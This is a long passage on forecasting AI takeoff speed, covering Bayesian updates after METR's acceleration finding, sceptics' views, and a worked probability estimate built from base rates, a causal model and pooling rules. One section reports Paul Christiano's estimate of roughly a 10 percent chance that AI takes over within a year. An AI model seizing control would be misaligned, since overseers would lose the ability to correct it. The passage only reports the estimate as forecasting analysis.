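An outcome with a 4 percent chance should happen about 1 time in 25, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong. The surprise should lower trust in the model only if another explanation made the outcome more likely. Suppose a forecaster puts 80 percent trust in a model that gave the outcome a 4 percent chance, and 20 percent in a rival that gave it a 20 percent chance. After the outcome occurs, trust in the first model falls to 44 percent, or (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the rival had also given it a 4 percent chance, trust would not change. Measurement error is also a rival explanation, and METR's all-developer estimate is a reason to take it seriously.

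Forecasters who trust the model less should also trust the filtered date of February 2027 less. That date comes from the few runs that predicted the acceleration, and some of them may have done so for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Researchers could test this by comparing the experiments that AI systems and people choose. If AI's taste turned out to be much worse, those runs would be unreliable for forecasting 2027 even though they matched the factor of 1.7.

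Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had failed, including wrong parameter values and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the reason, the simple extrapolations deserve more weight than they would if the model had predicted the acceleration.

The model's dates had also changed a lot before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) delayed the median date for full coding automation by 3 to 5 years, mainly because the team had changed how it modeled AI research. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the length of task such an AI must handle from three years to one. Revising in both directions is healthy, since a forecaster who always revised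 the same way could have anticipated the next change. But revisions this large over eleven months imply a wide range around any new date.

### The sceptics' readings

Some forecasters accept METR's measurement but doubt that it implies a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. But he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

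Ege Erdil, who had earlier reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, is more doubtful. In a debate with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo's odds are four times Erdil's, or a little more, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds.

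Another objection is that the acceleration may be a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the company may have trained the model with more compute than its trend implied. If so, progress could slow again as compute returns to trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimize for the benchmarks in its own index, which would inflate its scores. METR's finding about compute answers the first point, but only for readers who trust the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz replies that the public models alone do look like one jump at Mythos, but that adding Anthropic's internal models shows continuing acceleration. Neither reply rules out inflated benchmark scores.

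In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees no such rapid progress. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. But AI research may contain more tasks with quick, checkable results than ordinary office work does, so slow progress in an office is only weak evidence against fast progress at Anthropic.

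### Christiano's forecast

In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He based this on a causal argument that as companies automate AI development, the amount and quality of the labor they put into it could both rise quickly. He put the risk that AI takes over within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

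Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

This forecast is consistent with his belief in continuous progress, since he sees the acceleration as already under way. But it makes a fast takeoff more likely by his economic definition. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. Slow adoption could still keep output from doubling that quickly.

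Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's are both conditional on developers not slowing down. If companies do slow down and no superintelligence appears, that outcome won't show whether either forecast was right.

### Whether the acceleration will persist, compound or fade

A doubled pace does not continue automatically. Suppose software was improving threefold a year until AI's help tripled that pace, and that help then stopped growing. With β at 0.5, the extra progress would make ideas harder to find, and half of the gain in pace would disappear within about six months. The higher pace can therefore last a year only if AI's help keeps growing or something else supplies part of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, which leaves less than a year of evidence about AI's own effect.

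If AI's help grows faster than ideas get harder to find, the acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that simply extending this pattern leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz warns that such calculations are fragile, because small errors in past data make large differences later. The AI Futures Project's figures for the acceleration factor are 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months, and at that rate the factor reaches 10 in about a year. But nobody measured AI's effect in May accurately enough to tell 1.2 from 1.35. If the true figure was 1.35, the part above 1 took six months to double, and reaching 10 takes about 22 months.

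The capabilities index should help distinguish between the possibilities. In the six months from November 2026, it would rise by seven or eight points at Anthropic's old pace, by 14 or 15 at its recent pace, and by more if the acceleration compounds. Outsiders may not see the result in time, because the strongest evidence of acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. Tests of public models are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

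## A worked forecast of takeoff speed

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from how much progress will accelerate afterward. METR's report moved Davidson strongly toward an early date for automation but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. Takeoff speed is the second question, which can be made specific: if a superhuman AI researcher exists, will the next twelve months bring at least five years of progress at the 2024–25 pace? The forecast here is an illustration. Several of its inputs are guesses, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

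### Earlier blended forecasts

Muehlhauser (2013) suggested in *Model Combination and Adjustment* weighting several reference classes by relevance, then adjusting the result if a known cause makes the case different. His example was choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food all favor a Thai restaurant. If the diner then tastes a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should expect to enjoy the meal less.

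Real adjustments are harder because forecasters can foresee an obstacle without knowing whether anyone will find a way around it. Muehlhauser also cited the speed of computer processors, which rose for decades and stalled around 2004 because of heat and power consumption. A researcher working for him checked the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps to see whether anyone had predicted this. Engineers had identified the main obstacles well in advance and expected them in about 2003 to 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall, and the roadmaps' speed targets stayed far too high for years. Forecasters who know that a shortage of computing power could limit AI research are in a similar position.

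Epoch AI combined forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Its staff weighted five models by how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and separately weighted five judgment-based forecasts, including a survey of researchers and a prediction site. Pooling the models linearly gave a median date of 2089, and pooling the judgment-based forecasts logarithmically gave 2045.

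The staff disagreed about the weights. One person gave 83 percent of the weight to Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power AI needs by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Another gave it 14 percent. For 2050, the first person's weights give a combined probability of about 41 percent, and the second's give about 16 percent. The pooling method matters less than the weights for this date, although Epoch AI warned that it matters even more. With the average weights, linear pooling gives 29 percent and logarithmic pooling gives 24 percent.

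The AI Futures Project also used a weighted mixture in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then adjusted it by judgment. Brendan Halstead, a team member, thought a 70 percent chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60 percent. He also capped the length of takeoff in most simulations, because the model leaves out automated hardware research, and set a six-month minimum in a random quarter of them, in case the model had missed steps that have to happen in sequence.

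### Fixing the measure

Before October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year, so five years of progress at that rate is 75 points. The twelve months begin when a judge named in advance, such as METR, concludes that a company has a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast is void if developers deliberately slow down.

A different measure could give a different answer. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests counting how many years of progress at the old human pace physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. AI could gain 75 points on the index while those fields, which depend on factories and physical experiments, advance much less. The answer also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that progress had already accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in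 2024, so five years of progress at the 2024–25 pace requires a larger gain than five years at the earlier pace.

Because research abilities are getting harder to test, the forecaster should also name a substitute for the index. One option is effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. The AI Futures Project assumes each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points on the index, so a forecaster can convert between the two.

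### Three base rates

The first reference class is AI Impacts' set of technology trends. Five years of progress in one year is a jump of four years by AI Impacts' formula. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance each year of a robust jump of more than a century. Jumps of four years must be more common. If they are ten times as common, which is a guess, the chance is 1 percent each year.

The second reference class is Hanson's growth modes. His estimates imply about one transition to a new mode for every 13 doublings of world output. If the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is as likely to start a new mode as an average doubling, the probability that it does so is 8 percent. This class fits badly because it measures output instead of AI capability. The forecast includes it because it contains transitions as large as the ones some people expect from AI.

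The third class is research where people already use AI heavily. In 2026 the most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved at about 70 times the earlier rate, and OpenSSL reported vulnerabilities at about 11 times the 2025 rate. Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast as before. METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency. Two of these ten records sped up at least fivefold, so the rule of succession gives a probability of 3/12, or 25 percent. Treating the seven efficiency records as one would raise this to 50 percent. The lower figure is safer, since the two fast fields attracted attention because they sped up.

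The average of 1, 8 and 25 percent is about 11 percent, which the forecaster can round to 10.

### Running the causal model

Suppose software supplied half of the progress in 2024–25 and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Compute then contributes half a year of progress at the old pace, so software has to contribute nine times its old annual amount. If software efficiency used to triple each year, it must now improve 3⁹-fold, or about 20,000-fold. That is 4.3 orders of magnitude, and Forethought put the remaining room for improvement at 6 to 16. Davidson has conceded that the uncertainty about those limits is wider than his simulations allowed, but the limits would have to be much lower to affect this question.

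The next input is how fast software improves at the start of the year. METR's doubled overall pace already implies that software improves 3 times as fast as before. If λ, the returns to more research effort, is 0.6, a thousandfold rise in effort would make software improve 63 times as fast as before. The forecaster treats 3 to 63 as an 80 percent range, with a midpoint of about 14 on a logarithmic scale.

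Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r, the returns to research. With β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, set at 0.5, the growth equation gives the starting pace that software needs:

needed pace = (1 − 3^(−9*k*)) ÷ (*k* × ln 3), where *k* = β × (r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant and the answer is 9.

| r | Where the value comes from | Starting pace needed | Chance of reaching it |
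|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Records of AI software, if compute is scarce | 39 | 19% |
| 1.0 | OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 | 9 | 64% |
| 1.4 | Records of AI software, if compute is not a limit | 3.9 | 85% |

Davidson thinks a doubled pace without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that compute could still become a limit later. This is a reason to give the low value some weight, but less than the others. Weights of 25, 35 and 40 percent give an overall probability of 61 percent. Doubling β would lower it by only about a point, because faster depletion of ideas slows progress when returns are low but is outweighed by stronger feedback when returns are high. The calculation treats the starting pace and r as unrelated, although a shortage of compute would lower both.

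### Correcting for past errors

Most of the known corrections don't apply to this question. Todd's factor for company leaders and the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated for AI 2027 both adjust the dates of events. The forecasting errors also went in both directions. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, while the same team's newer model assigned a very low probability to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report.

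Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range without moving its midpoint. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the answer only 70 percent of the time on the worst benchmark. If 3 to 63 is really a 70 percent range, the three probabilities become 24, 61 and 80 percent. The total falls only from 61 to 60 percent, because the lowest probability rises while the other two fall.

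### Pooling the forecasts

The base rates give a probability of 10 percent, and the causal model gives 60 percent. The forecaster weights the two estimates equally because nobody has a record to estimate better weights from. Linear pooling then gives 35 percent, and logarithmic pooling gives 29 percent.

The choice of pooling rule matters much more when one forecast is extreme. A forecaster who had used only the technology trends would be pooling 1 percent with 60 percent. Linear pooling would give about 30 percent, and logarithmic pooling 11 percent.

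Epoch AI uses both rules. It reasons that linear pooling suits models that start from different assumptions, because each weight can stand for the probability that a model's assumptions are right, and that logarithmic pooling suits forecasts that are already somebody's overall judgment. Logarithmic pooling is also sensitive to small probabilities, and the 1 percent used here is partly a guess. If four-year jumps are thirty times as common as jumps of a century, rather than ten times, that 1 percent becomes 3 percent. The logarithmic result then rises from 11 to 18 percent, while the linear result rises by only one percentage point.

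Linear pooling is the better choice here because neither the base rates nor the causal model is an overall judgment. The base rates leave out nearly everything known about how AI research works, and the causal model leaves out how often such accelerations have happened.

### A reserve for model failure

Reading the weights as probabilities assumes that one of the two approaches is right, but both could be wrong. For example, the growth equation leaves out the difference between improving a test score and improving what the test is supposed to measure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a model that includes this difference. In this model, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in February 2029 if AI's judgment about which measures track real value improves slowly, and in June 2027 if that judgment improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes for research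 judgment in general.

The forecaster therefore sets aside 20 percent for the possibility that neither approach is right. There is no formula for this share, though Halstead slowed down a quarter of his simulations to account for unknown obstacles, which suggests a similar size. If neither approach is right, the forecaster gives equal chances to less than two years of progress, two to five years, and five or more, so the probability of a "yes" is one-third. The final forecast is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 33, or about 35 percent.

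The reserve barely changes this result because one-third happens to be close to 35 percent. But it would keep the final forecast between 7 and 87 percent even if both approaches gave 0 percent or both gave 100 percent.

### Evidence counted twice

Suppose a forecaster estimates both the base rate and the causal model's r from the history of US growth. Fifteen decades without a lasting acceleration give a base rate of 6 percent. The same history implies an r of about 0.3, which gives about 11 percent in the causal model. The two figures agree because both come from the same 150 years of steady growth, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. If the forecaster adds an independent forecast of 60 percent and weights all three equally, the result is 26 percent. Averaging the two growth-based figures into one forecast first raises the result to 34 percent.

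Something similar can happen when one person chooses all the inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting automated coding gave him nearly the same date "independently," and this made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. Although he didn't calculate the results beforehand, his general expectations about AI could have influenced each guess.

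METR's finding is also easy to count more than once. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Faster progress must mean that at least one stage is stronger than expected. Someone who doubts that AI's labor caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more progress than previously thought. Raising the estimate for every stage enough to explain the whole acceleration would count the same evidence three times.

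The worked forecast has some of this overlap, because METR's finding is one of the ten research records and also sets the bottom of the range for the starting pace. Removing it from the records only changes the third base rate from 25 to 27 percent. Copying other people's adjustments would create a more serious overlap. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland raised his chance of a fast takeoff partly because companies could shift to research that needs less compute. A forecaster who has already given high values of r more weight for that reason shouldn't also raise the final answer for it.

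### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the central case, and includes the reserve:

| Change | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 35% | 30% |
| Base rate of 1% or 25% | 31% or 41% | 15% or 40% |
| r of 0.5 or 1.4 in every simulation | 20% or 43% | 19% or 39% |
| Three-quarters of the weight on the base rates or on the causal model | 25% or 45% | 21% or 42% |
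| Midpoint of the starting pace at 7 or 28 | 28% or 40% | 25% or 35% |
| No reserve, or a reserve of 40% | 35% or 34% | 29% or 31% |

With linear pooling, the returns to research move the answer most, by 23 points, slightly more than the weights do. With logarithmic pooling, the reference class moves it most, by 25 points. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about which question deserves more study simply because they pool differently.

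A forecaster who uses linear pooling should put more effort into measuring how much compute limits research than into finding more historical precedents. The weights given to the base rate and the causal model matter almost as much, but no experiment can determine them before takeoff.

### Observations that would change the forecast

Forecasters who decide in advance how they will respond to new evidence have less room to explain it away. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that, among other things that would change his mind, AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would favor earlier dates and growing twofold or less would favor later ones. But he didn't say how far he would revise his dates. He also expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the next year, and METR's report appeared ten months later.

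The wording of such commitments needs to be exact. Anthropic's threshold is double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In early November 2026, the company said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. The policy leaves room to argue about which period sets the earlier pace and how strong the evidence must be. Whether the threshold has been met could also depend on the choice of data, since METR's estimate was much lower when it included other developers' models.

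For the worked forecast, a forecaster could commit to these revisions, each made separately from the central 35 percent:

| Observation before a superhuman AI researcher exists | Revision | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with randomly assigned compute budgets find that extra AI labor adds little without more compute | Set r to 0.5 | 20% |
| The same experiments find that extra labor helps greatly even with fixed compute | Drop the 0.5 value | 39% |
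| Four of METR's seven efficiency records speed up at least fivefold | Raise the third base rate to 58% | 40% |
| Anthropic's index rises by more than 20 points from November 2026 to May 2027 | Double the odds | 52% |
| The index rises by less than 10 points in that time | Halve the odds | 21% |

The ratio of 2 for the index is a judgment. The result would show whether the current acceleration is compounding, but it is an imperfect guide to what happens after people stop doing the research, because they still do much of it now. A forecaster who doubles the odds because the index rose fast shouldn't also raise the starting pace for the same reason. More solved mathematics problems should change the forecast very little, since AI could keep solving them whether or not AI research was about to accelerate fivefold.
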